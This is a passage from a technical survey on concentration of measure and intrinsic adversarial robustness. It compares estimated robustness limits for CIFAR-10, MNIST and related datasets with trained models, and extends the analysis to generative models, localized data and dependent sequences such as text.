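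- For the upper limit, take the set that expands least under μ among those with probability at least ε + δ. Its sample share is at least ε, so the search considers it, and the sample share of its expansion is at most δ above the true probability.

The condition on expanded sets is harder to meet, because a simple collection can have complicated expansions. Mahloujifar and colleagues also tried regions defined by neural networks, for which nobody has such a guarantee, and found a large gap between results on training and test images.

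The estimate provably converges to h itself for two collections of sets. For ℓ∞ distance, each set is everything outside a union of T boxes (hyperrectangles). For Euclidean distance, each set is a union of T balls. Under mild conditions, convergence holds with probability 1 as T grows if the sample contains at least T⁴ images. With 40 boxes, that is 2.56 million images, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000. The theorem also assumes that the search finds the best set in the collection, which a practical search may not do. It therefore supports the general approach but does not guarantee that any particular estimate is accurate.

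### Which way the estimate errs

A search over fewer sets may miss regions that expand more slowly than the ones it finds, so the result is an upper bound on h, apart from sampling error. With the same caveat, one minus the result is a lower bound on intrinsic robustness, the highest robustness that any classifier with that much error could achieve.

Sampling error is easy to check by finding the region on one part of the data and measuring its expansion on the rest. Because the region is chosen without using the test images, the share of them in its expansion is an unbiased estimate of the true probability. With 30,000 test images and a share of 6%, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points.

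Finding a slowly expanding region proves that concentration does not force a high adversarial risk at that error rate and perturbation budget. A search that finds no such region does not prove the opposite, because a better search might find one. Even when a search succeeds, a classifier whose errors make up that region may be impossible to learn.

### Boxes and balls

For ℓ∞ distance, Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for an error region that avoids dense clusters of images, because small perturbations would move many of a cluster's images into an error region inside it. Their algorithm ranks the training images by distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, groups the most tightly packed ones into T clusters, and draws a box around each cluster. The error region is everything outside the boxes. The algorithm adjusts the number of clustered images until this region contains the required share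 of images.

On CIFAR-10, a region containing 5.94% of the test images grew to contain 18.13% when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. The same region grew to only 13.69% on the training images, so the search had partly fitted the training sample. The test figure is the relevant one, although it may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose T using test results.

They also compared regions with the adversarially trained models of Aleksander Madry and colleagues, at similar levels of ordinary error:

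| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Region: error | Region: risk | Trained model: error | Trained model: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |

On CIFAR-10, the model's risk was almost 24 points higher than the region's, even though the model's ordinary error was lower. Concentration cannot account for that difference. On MNIST the two risks were close, and Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the model was near the intrinsic limit. This does not follow, because the region gives only an upper bound on h, and a later search did find a much better region.

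For Euclidean distance, the algorithm builds a region from balls centred on training images, adding at each step the ball that enlarges the region's expansion least. On CIFAR-10, a region containing 5.14% of the images expanded to 5.83% at a perturbation budget of 0.49, and one containing 5.12% expanded to 6.56% at a budget of 0.98. On MNIST, a region containing 1.08% expanded to 2.12% at a budget of 1.5. At the same budget, a robust model by Lukas Schott and colleagues with an error of 1.00% had an adversarial risk of 20%.

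### Half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces. Their reason comes from an extension of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to Gaussians whose coordinates are correlated. If the covariance matrix is Σ, every set of probability ε satisfies

μ(E_b) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + b/s),

where s is the largest factor by which the square root of Σ can stretch a vector, measured in the chosen ℓp distance. For Euclidean distance, s is the standard deviation in the direction in which the data vary most, and a half-space perpendicular to that direction attains the bound. If the data vary ten times as much in one direction as in a standard Gaussian, an adversary may need ten times the budget, however many other directions there are.

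Half-spaces also make the calculation exact. The ℓ∞ distance from an input x to the half-space w·x + a ≤ 0 is (w·x + a) divided by the sum of the absolute weights in w, or zero if x is inside. The expansion of a half-space is therefore another half-space, and a program only has to count the images in it.

The search looks for weights with a small absolute sum along which the images vary greatly. It starts from the principal components of the data, the perpendicular directions that successively capture the most variation. It raises their entries to various powers, which shifts weight between pixels, and keeps the half-space that expands least. The table compares the results with those for boxes, giving each region's share of the test images before and after expansion.

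| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

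For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the estimated attainable robustness from about 82% to above 93%. On MNIST at 0.3, the half-space has a risk of 1.75%, about a sixth of the 10.70% for Madry's model, so that model was not close to the limit set by concentration.

Such slow growth is possible because, as in the Gaussian case, a half-space can depend on a single coordinate. Suppose one pixel's brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the region consists of the images in which it exceeds 0.95. An adversary who can change that brightness by at most 8/255 can move an image into the region only if the brightness already exceeds about 0.919, so the region grows from 5% of images to 8.1%.

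Prescott and colleagues tested their method on 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian with 784 coordinates, for which the true value of h is known. With a budget of 1, the region of probability one half that grows least expands to 84.13%, and their search found one that expanded to 84.18%. For an error region of probability 5%, the true value is 25.95%. Searching over half-spaces gave 26.37% and searching over boxes gave 89.75%, so the box method can overstate h by a factor of more than three.

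This check favours half-spaces, which are the slowest-expanding sets for a Gaussian but may not be for images. On CIFAR-10, though, a better collection of sets could hardly change the conclusion. A region can't shrink when expanded, so h(5.22%, 8/255) is at least 5.22%, and the half-space gives an upper bound of about 6.28%.

The general guarantee for half-spaces in n dimensions requires a sample of order n·log n/δ², and the guarantee for boxes or balls requires a sample about T·log T times as large. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 1%, even the smaller requirement is about 250 million images, times an unspecified constant. The evidence for the 6.28% therefore comes from the separate test images, where the standard deviation over five random splits of the data was 0.13 points.

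### Where real errors fall

Zhang and Evans object that a trained classifier is unlikely to make its errors in such a convenient region, as their example of two Gaussian clusters illustrates. Relabelling every image could make the classes much harder to learn, but it would not change the function h, which depends only on the inputs.

Their remedy is to consider only regions with sufficiently doubtful labels. For each image, they compare the dataset's label with the labels that several people chose. The label uncertainty is

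1 − (share who chose the dataset's label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

If the dataset's label is "cat" and 90% of people chose cat, 8% dog and 2% frog, the score is 1 − 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.18. A score of 0 means everyone chose the dataset's label, 1 means another label was just as popular, and 2 means everyone chose the same other label. The uncertainty of a region is the average score of its images.

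The human labels come from CIFAR-10H, which covers the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of these images have a label uncertainty score below 0.1. For leading models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Zhang and Evans found that the images each model misclassified had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images. Among the models they trained themselves, the more accurate ones made their errors on more uncertain images.

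They then repeated the search, also requiring an uncertainty of at least 0.17. The table gives the estimated attainable robustness on test images for a required error of 5%.

| Distance | Budget | Any region | Uncertain regions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| Euclidean | 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Euclidean | 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
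| Euclidean | 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, the condition lowers the estimate by only 1.4 points. In the comparison that Zhang and Evans emphasize, for an error of about 8%, it lowers the estimate from 90% to 82%. The best model at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%. Part of the 8-point drop may come from the search method, since the unrestricted baselines included half-spaces, while the restricted search used only unions of cubes.

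The restricted search found a region of doubtful images that leaves 82% of inputs out of the adversary's reach. Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the most robustness one can hope for at that level of error. Apart from sampling error, however, it is a lower bound on that maximum, because a better search might find a region that leaves more inputs out of reach. The earlier box estimate for CIFAR-10 was also about 82% before half-spaces raised it above 93%. The result therefore answers the objection better than it explains the failures of trained models, since concentration permits a robustness of at least about 82% even if a classifier's errors have to fall on images that people find doubtful.

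Errors in the human labels make the estimate less certain. Zhang and Evans prove that, in the limit of many samples, the estimate lies between the true values for uncertainty thresholds of 0.17 − δ/ε and 0.17 + δ/ε. Here δ bounds the total error in the label shares, averaged over all images. With ε = 5%, a δ of 0.01 shifts the threshold by 0.2, more than the threshold itself. The method also needs several human labels per image, which few datasets have. A program for finding label errors was a poor substitute because the images it flagged matched human uncertainty only weakly.

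### Limits from optimal transport

In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) derive a different limit that depends on the labels. It uses the corrupted-input definition and applies to two equally frequent classes.

Suppose an image from one class is at most 2b away from an image from the other. Under the usual distance measures, an adversary who can move any image by up to b can turn both into the image halfway between them. Any label a classifier gives that image is wrong for one of the originals. If a sample has ten images of each class and contains three such pairs with no image in common, the adversary can make any classifier fail on at least three of the 20 images, or 15%.

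A program finds the largest possible number of pairs that share no images, which gives the best bound. For a whole distribution, pairing becomes a transport problem, which means moving one class onto the other. Let C be the smallest share of the class that must move to an image it cannot be confused with. The lowest possible adversarial risk is then exactly (1 − C)/2, and some classifier attains it.

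For two Gaussian classes with variance 1 in every direction and centres at distance m from their midpoint, the lowest possible risk under Euclidean attacks of size up to b is 1 − Φ(m − b), for b up to m. When m = 3, this risk is 0.13% without an attack and 15.9% at b = 2.

An ℓ∞ adversary can raise the lowest possible risk far more when the classes differ slightly in many features. For example, 10,000 features might each have variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. Then m is again 3, but a budget of 0.02 per feature raises the lowest possible risk to 15.9%, and a budget of 0.03 makes the classes indistinguishable. Yet a half-space that depends on one feature and holds 1% of these inputs grows to only about 1.05% at a budget of 0.02. A task can therefore have no robust classifier under the corrupted-input definition even when h is barely larger than ε.

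Bhagoji and colleagues point out that their limit, unlike concentration bounds, applies even if some classifier has no ordinary error, and that it can be positive at any budget. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the transport approach and derives explicit bounds from the geometry of each class.

For real images, Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of two classes. Under ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the bound was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. On CIFAR-10 it became positive only above 0.2, more than six times the usual budget of 8/255. The bounds were more informative for Euclidean attacks, where the gap between the bound and the risk of adversarially trained networks widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Beyond a Euclidean budget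 of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training no longer converged.

Like the measured distances between classes, a zero from such a small sample is weak evidence about the distribution. The sample bound also tends to be too low, because a classifier can fit a finite sample better than the whole distribution. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the paper does not establish how the transport cost on a sample relates to the cost on the underlying distribution.

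### The gap in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The most robust one labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Its ordinary error is 6.4%, and its measured adversarial risk is 24.72%. The true risk could be higher, since a stronger attack might succeed more often.

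The record model uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step before each activation function in an adversarially trained network. This step blocks small variations of a feature around its mean, so an adversary has to change the feature more to affect later layers.

In 2018, Madry's model had a robust accuracy of 47% on the same dataset at the same budget. Researchers have since raised this by 28 points on the same inputs, so concentration cannot have caused most of the older model's failures.

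The estimates of h also show how much of the current risk concentration could explain. The estimate of 90% attainable robustness at an error of 8% also applies at 6.4%, because any region that holds at least 8% of the images holds at least 6.4%. The record model's robustness is therefore about 15 points below what concentration is known to permit. If the model's errors have to fall on images with doubtful labels, the estimate drops to 82% and the gap to about 7 points. Both gaps are lower bounds, because a better search could only raise the estimates of attainable robustness.

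In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how far larger models and more data could close the gap. They trained networks of different sizes on sets of synthetic images that varied in size and quality, and fitted curves to the results. Their best network reached 74% robust accuracy, a record at the time, after training on 300 million synthetic images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The curves level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, the methods of the time would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human performance.

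Human performance is also about 90%, according to a small study in which Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had fooled their best network. The researchers estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. In one example, the attack altered a picture of a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse".

These images affect the comparison with h because RobustBench uses the corrupted-input definition, which counts a failure even when the model correctly labels a changed animal. The model's error-region risk could therefore be lower than 24.72%, which would narrow the gap. It could also be higher, because standard attacks do not search for images whose true label has changed while the model's answer has not.

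## Data that occupy a small part of the input space

The estimates from image samples don't depend on any assumption about how images arise. Other researchers start with such an assumption but disagree about what follows. Some treat images as the output of a smooth function applied to random noise, which would make them concentrated. Others point out that images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and argue that this makes robust classification possible. Confusingly, they at first called this property "concentration" too.

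### Two meanings of "concentrated"

Concentration in Lévy's sense depends on distance, because every set with half the probability must lie close to almost every input. A distribution is localized if a set of very small volume holds most of its probability, a definition that doesn't involve distance. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) call a class of n-dimensional inputs (C, a, δ)-concentrated if some set of volume at most C·exp(−a·n) holds at least 1 − δ of its probability. In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) renamed this property localization.

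Neither concentration in Lévy's sense nor localization implies the other. On the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, with Euclidean distance divided by √n, the uniform distribution is concentrated for large n, but it is not localized, because a set with 99% of the probability fills 99% of the volume. A distribution that puts half its probability uniformly on the small cube [0, 0.1]ⁿ and half on [0.9, 1]ⁿ is localized, because the two small cubes together fill only 2·10⁻ⁿ of the volume. But it is not concentrated, because the small cubes are 0.8 apart and so α(b) = 1/2 for every b below 0.8.

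A distribution can also have both properties. The 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues gives the example of the uniform distribution on a shrunken cube [0, a]ⁿ. For a = 1/2 and n = 3,072, the cube has a volume of about 10⁻⁹²⁵. If distance is the number of changed coordinates, α(b) is still at most 2·exp(−b²/n) for every a. Under Euclidean distance, shrinking the cube reduces the adversary's budget and the typical distance between inputs by the same factor. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues can therefore still apply when the volume is tiny.

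### Images from a single smooth generator

A generative model is a function g, usually a neural network, that turns a vector of random Gaussian numbers (the latent vector) into an image. If g is L-Lipschitz, the images inherit the concentration of the Gaussian, with distances stretched by at most L. Fawzi and colleagues use this to bound the distance to a different prediction. For any classifier that gives K labels equally often, the share of images within b of a different prediction is at least

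K·[Φ(t + b/L) − Φ(t)], where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K).

For each label, the latent vectors that lead to other labels have probability 1 − 1/K. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, expanding this set by a distance b/L adds at least the probability in brackets. Summing over the labels gives the factor of K. With ten labels, a budget of L is enough to change the label of 89% of images. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

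Images from a smooth generator with 100 latent numbers are as localized as possible, because they lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which has zero volume in a space of thousands of pixel values. They are still concentrated if L is small compared with the typical distance between images.

Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100 latent dimensions on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and estimated how much the generators stretch distances. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of images have a neighbor that the classifier labels differently, as a percentage of the typical length of an image vector. The classifiers are a standard network for SVHN and an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10.

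| Dataset | Upper limit for any classifier | Measured, moving only to generated images | Measured, moving to any image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The limits are more than ten times the distances in the middle column. When distances are measured between latent vectors instead of images, the limit is only 2.4 times the networks' distances on SVHN and 4.4 times on CIFAR-10. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from assuming that the generator stretches every move in latent space by close to the maximum.

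The last column is smaller because the classifiers also fail on images that the generator cannot produce. Fawzi and colleagues show that giving every image the label of the nearest generated image can limit this weakness. If an adversary moves a generated image x to x′, the generated image y nearest to x′ is at least as close to x′ as x is, so y is at most twice as far from x as x′ is. The attack can therefore succeed only if a generated image with a different label lies within that distance of x. On CIFAR-10, this relabeling would raise the last figure to at least 0.4%, provided one could reliably find the nearest generated image.

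Conversely, if people are robust to small changes, then photographs cannot come from a very smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent vector. Suppose images form two equally common groups at distance D, with only 2% of images in between. The latent vectors for each group have probability 49%, and two such sets of Gaussian vectors are never more than 0.05 apart. The generator has to stretch this gap to D, so L is at least about 20D, and a budget of L is far larger than the distance between the groups.

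### A separate generator for each class

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, avoid this problem by using a different generator for each class. If class i has share p_i, ordinary error ε_i and a generator with Lipschitz constant L_i, the adversarial risk is at least

Σ p_i·Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε_i) + b/L_i).

The constants only have to hold near most latent vectors, though this makes the bound slightly weaker. To estimate them, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 latent vectors per class, tried 2,000 random neighbours of each, recorded the largest stretch for each vector, and took the 99.9th percentile of those values. The estimates ranged from 7.8 to 10.3 for the digits 0 to 4, and from 10.4 to 14.5 for airliners, jeeps and three kinds of animal. A single generator for all ten digits had a constant of 27.

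With that value, Zhang and colleagues found that the bound of Fawzi and colleagues gave no information about perturbations shorter than 3.0. This is true of the simplified bound, but the formula above implies that at least 18% of images are within 3.0 of an input with a different prediction.

They then trained classifiers on generated images and compared the classifiers' accuracy under attack with the theoretical limits. These limits assume an ordinary error of 1.5% for digits and 15% for images from ten ImageNet classes.

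| Generated images | Euclidean budget | Upper limit on robust accuracy | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Digits | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Digits | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet classes | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet classes | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet classes | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The true limits are probably higher. The published figures match the version of the bound that assumes the same error in every class. If all the errors fell in two ImageNet classes, the limit at a budget of 3 would be about 84%. The random search also tends to underestimate L. If a linear generator stretched one of 100 latent directions far more than the others, the search would find only about half the true value of L.

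Zhang and colleagues also restricted the adversary to images that the generators can produce, by searching over latent vectors. The classifiers were much more robust to this adversary, and closer to the limit, especially on the ImageNet classes. The search is difficult and may have missed some errors, but the result suggests that many of the failures are on images outside the generated distribution, where concentration does not explain them.

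### From generated images to photographs

Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to real images that a generator only approximates. For ten equally frequent labels, the average distance from a real image to a different prediction is at most 0.47·L + w, where w is the transport distance W between the generated and real distributions.

This is useful only if w is as small as the perturbations of interest. For CIFAR-10, a w below 0.5 would require matching generated images to real ones with a typical difference of about 2 of the 255 brightness levels. A generator with 100 latent numbers is unlikely to be that accurate, even if its images look convincing.

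Newer generators are much better, but the concentration guaranteed for them can be weak. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many steps. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025) shows that if these steps contract distances, every 1-Lipschitz function on a class concentrates around its mean, with Gaussian-type tails of width σ plus a small extra term. This width need not be small compared with the typical distance between images. In the paper's generated images, the variances along successive principal components fell roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the first component carries about 61% of the total variance. For a Gaussian with these variances, raising the risk from 1% to 99% can take perturbations 2.6 times as large as the typical distance between inputs, however many pixels there are.

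Generated images may also be simpler than photographs. Ghane and colleagues found that linear classifiers had nearly the same test error on images from diffusion models as on Gaussian data with the same class means and covariances. They cite earlier work by Loureiro and colleagues in which a similar match held for images from an older kind of generator but not for real CIFAR-10 images.

### Does robustness require a small volume?

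Pal and colleagues observe that people classify photographs robustly, and ask what this implies about the data. They use the corrupted-input definition and allow labels to be partly random. Inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, under Euclidean distance. Suppose a classifier has adversarial risk at most δ at budget b. Then for at least one class k, some set of volume at most C·exp(−n·b) contains a fraction of at least 1 − δ of the class, where C is the volume of the region that the classifier labels k. If there are K equally frequent classes, the same result holds for every class, with Kδ in place of δ and the volume of the largest such region in place of C.

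For the proof, let A be the region labelled k, and let A⁻ be the set of points whose surrounding ball of radius b lies entirely in A. The classifier withstands attacks on class k only in A⁻, so for some class A⁻ holds at least 1 − δ of the probability. Expanding A⁻ by b keeps it inside A, so by the Brunn–Minkowski inequality

Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A⁻)^(1/n) + b·Vol(unit ball)^(1/n).

The unit ball is at least as large as A, so Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − b)ⁿ·Vol(A) ≤ exp(−n·b)·Vol(A).

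The theorem assumes that no natural input lies within b of the edge of the unit ball. All the data are therefore in a ball of radius 1 − b, whose volume is at most exp(−n·b) times that of the unit ball, whether or not a robust classifier exists. With n = 3,072 and b = 0.1, exp(−n·b) is about 10⁻¹³³, and the ball of radius 0.9 fills an even smaller share of the unit ball, about 10⁻¹⁴¹. The existence of a robust classifier only implies a smaller constant C.

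The 2024 paper proves a similar result for an adversary who can change b pixels by any amount. This result needs no assumption about the edge, but the volume bound becomes C·exp(−b²/n), with C = 1/(1 − Vol(A)). If the adversary can change 10 of 784 pixels and the label covers a tenth of the cube, the bound is 98% of the total volume, so resistance to changes in a few pixels implies almost nothing about localization.

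### Separation is what makes robustness possible

Localization does not guarantee a robust classifier, because all the classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A distribution is strongly localized at budget b if each class k has a set S_k such that

- S_k holds at least 1 − δ of class k, and
- at most a share η of class k lies within 2b of the other classes' sets.

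Some classifier then has adversarial risk of at most δ + η. It assigns label k to all points within b of S_k, except those also within b of another class's set. An input in S_k that is more than 2b from the other sets keeps its label when moved by any distance up to b. The 2024 paper extends this result to any distance.

This proof does not use the volume of the sets S_k, which can be large as long as they are far enough apart. The result is therefore similar to that of Yang and colleagues for separated classes, and both are compatible with the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues.

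One example from the 2023 paper has two classes in the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ. Class 1 is uniform on a slab of thickness h around the flat surface x₁ = 0, and class 2 is uniform on a slab of the same thickness around x₂ = 0. The classifier constructed above has a risk of at most h/2 + 2b, which is 10.5% for h = 0.01 and b = 0.05. Each slab then fills 0.5% of the cube whatever the value of n, so its share of the volume is not exponentially small. At a budget of 1, the adversary can push any input into the region where the slabs cross, so every classifier has a risk of at least 1/2. For n = 3,072, that budget is only 2% of the typical distance between inputs.

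Pal and colleagues also build a practical classifier for classes that lie near different low-dimensional subspaces, such as planes through the origin. It treats an input x as a combination of training images s₁, …, s_M plus an error, and favours combinations with small total weight. The calculation has a geometric form:

1. Define a polytope as the set of all vectors d with |⟨s_i, d⟩| ≤ 1 for every training image.
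2. Multiply x by a constant λ and find the closest point of the polytope.
3. Find the training images whose constraints hold with equality at that point, and predict their most common label.

All inputs that project onto the same face of the polytope have the same active training images and therefore the same label. The certified region around an input is a polyhedron, which can extend much farther in some directions than in others. On MNIST, the classifier was about 97% accurate. Attacks inside its certified regions reduced the accuracy of randomized smoothing, a standard certified defence, to below chance at a Euclidean budget of about 0.4, for images scaled to length 1. This comparison favours the new classifier, because the attacks were limited to changes that cannot alter its predictions.

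The guarantee assumes that the training images are clean and lie exactly on the subspaces. For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues first converted the images into features computed by another network, and did not establish whether small changes to an image could alter those features. They think natural classes are separated, since a slightly altered image of a dog does not look like a cat, but that the sets of dog and cat images may be too complex for a learner to find.

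### Localization and image resolution

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* examines how localization and robustness change with resolution. Its three datasets contain images of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), images of 30 kinds of food (Food-30), and images from ten AI generators, where the task is to identify the generator (ResynthDB). The researchers shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. For each dataset and resolution, they trained four network architectures with no defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the inputs, and with denoising of the inputs, for a total of 192 networks.

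To measure localization, they drew a box around each class along its principal components and calculated a rate, the negative logarithm of the box's volume divided by n. They used smaller images for this, from 32 to 96 pixels per side. For VegSeed, the average rate rose from 0.80 to 2.91, so the geometric mean of the box's side lengths shrank from 0.45 to 0.05 of the pixel range.

The rise is partly an artefact of sampling. An image with 96 pixels per side has 27,648 values, and some classes had only about 30,000 samples, all of them altered copies of a few hundred originals. With so few samples, the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. This effect would raise the rate by about 0.4 even for independent samples of pure noise. A new image would also often fall outside the box. Still, neighbouring pixels in photographs are so similar that the data are almost certainly localized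 to some degree.

The study concludes that localization removes the assumptions behind inevitability results. This is correct for the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, which depends on each class's maximum density. At a rate of 0.80, that bound is informative only if the adversary changes pixels by about half their range, and the attacks in the study succeeded with much smaller changes. But the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues doesn't assume bounded density, and the shrunken cube is both localized and concentrated.

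The researchers then measured the change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows this change, expressed in two ways, for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions.

| Dataset | Typical change per pixel value, in brightness levels (64 → 400) | Euclidean length of the change (64 → 400) |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
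| Food-30 | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

The change per pixel value fell by factors of 2.4 to 4.8, while the total length of the change grew. In a normal Lévy family with n proportional to the number of pixels, the length would stay constant and the change per value would fall by a factor of 6.25. At the highest resolution, forcing a particular wrong label required 2.3 to 3.9 times the mean squared change needed to cause any error, on average over the target labels. The study also proves that the extra change becomes negligible in high dimensions, but the proof assumes bounded densities, an assumption that the study's own measurements contradict.

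Higher resolution cannot make the same images more concentrated, although the pattern resembles concentration. Replacing each 4 × 4 block of pixels with its average turns an image with 256 pixels per side into one with 64. Averaging never increases the root-mean-square distance between two images, so by the rule for Lipschitz maps, α(b) is at least as large for the large images as for the small ones. The same scenes at ever higher resolution therefore cannot form a Lévy family at this scale.

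The averaging step also gives a more robust way to classify the large images, which is to shrink them and apply the network trained at 64 pixels per side. For VegSeed, the adversary would need about nine times the mean squared change that fooled the best network trained at 256, ignoring small differences in how the images were shrunk. This method reduces ordinary accuracy, because the networks trained on small images typically made more errors before any attack.

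## Text, feature vectors and quantum states

Researchers have to estimate or model the distribution of photographs, but some other kinds of input look more like the known Lévy families. A text is a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), a medical record is a list of features, and a quantum state is a unit vector of very high dimension. Each has a distance for which concentration theorems exist, but those theorems assume independent coordinates or a uniform distribution.

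### What independence provides

If an input's n coordinates are independent, an adversary can raise the risk from 1% to 99% by changing about 3.03√n of them, as calculated earlier. The coordinates can be bits, blood pressures or tokens. For a record with 30 features, that is about 17 features, more than half the record. For a text of 1,000 independent tokens, it is about 96 tokens, or 10%, and for 100,000 tokens it is about 960, or 1%.

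Real features are often redundant. Suppose a record's 10,000 features are 100 independent values, each copied 100 times. To turn one natural record into another, the adversary has to change all 100 copies of each value it alters. The budget is then about 30 values, or 3,000 features, which is 30% of the record, the same share as for 100 independent features.

### Dependent sequences

Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method*, measure dependence as follows. Take two sequences that agree up to coordinate i − 1 and differ at coordinate i. The mixing coefficient η_ij is the most that this difference can change the probability of any event involving coordinates j to n. Let M be the largest value, over all i, of 1 + η_i,i+1 + … + η_i,n. If a function F changes by at most 1 when one coordinate changes, then

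P(|F − E[F]| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(2nM²)).

The proof uses the same martingale argument as for independent coordinates, but revealing coordinate i now also changes the conditional distribution of later coordinates, so a step can be as large as M instead of 1.

For independent coordinates M = 1, and the exponent is only a quarter of the one in McDiarmid's inequality. Kontorovich and Ramanan quote a result by Marton with the better exponent −2t²/(nC²). Here C is the expected number of coordinates in which the two sequences differ when their continuations are matched as closely as possible, and it is at most M. Marton's transport argument then gives an adversarial budget of

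C·√(n/2)·[√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/γ)],

which is C times the budget for independent coordinates. A related inequality by Samson covers Euclidean distance between lists of numbers from 0 to 1, but only for convex functions, so it has the same limitation as Talagrand's.

In a Markov chain, each coordinate depends on the past only through the coordinate just before it. Let θ be the most that the current coordinate can change the probability of any event involving the next one. Then M is at most 1 + θ + θ² + …, which is 1/(1 − θ) if θ is below 1. For example, suppose the first bit is random and each later bit repeats the previous one with probability 75%. Then θ = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and M is at most 2.

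The table gives budgets for raising the risk from 1% to 99% on 10,000 bits. The last column shows how many flips the adversary needs if the error region is the 1% of strings with the most 1s.

| Sequence | Limit on M | Budget from the inequality | Flips needed for one error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bits | 1 | 303 | 233 |
| Each bit repeats the last with probability 75% | 2 | 607 | 403 |
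| Each bit repeats the last with probability 99% | 50 | More than 10,000 | 2,310 |

The fast-mixing chain is still concentrated, with a budget at most twice as large. The inequality is uninformative for the slow chain at this length, but it would be informative at a million bits, where the budget is 15% of the coordinates.

At the other extreme, all 10,000 coordinates are copies of one random bit, so only two strings can occur, all 0s and all 1s. Then θ = 1 and M = n, and the inequality gives no information at any length. A better proof would not help, because the two strings behave like two distant clusters, and α(b) = 1/2 for every b below n.

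### Is text concentrated?

Text has both short-range and long-range dependence. A word's influence on later words may fade quickly, but the language, subject and author usually stay the same throughout a text. If half of a collection is in English and half in French, α stays near 1/2 until the perturbation budget is large enough to turn French texts into English ones.

A persistent topic can weaken the bound. Suppose a hidden topic determines how likely each word is, and after every word there is a 1% chance of drawing a new topic at random. Kontorovich and Ramanan prove that the hidden chain's θ also controls the dependence among the words. Here θ is at most 0.99, so M is at most 100. The budget is then about 303√n words, which exceeds the length of the text until n reaches about 92,000, the length of a novel.

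For real language, M is probably close to n, because M is defined by the worst case over all possible beginnings, however rare, and some beginnings make a single word decisive for everything that follows. Text may still be concentrated even if M is large, because the inequality can be loose. The estimates of h described earlier come from images and simulated data, so they do not show whether text is concentrated.

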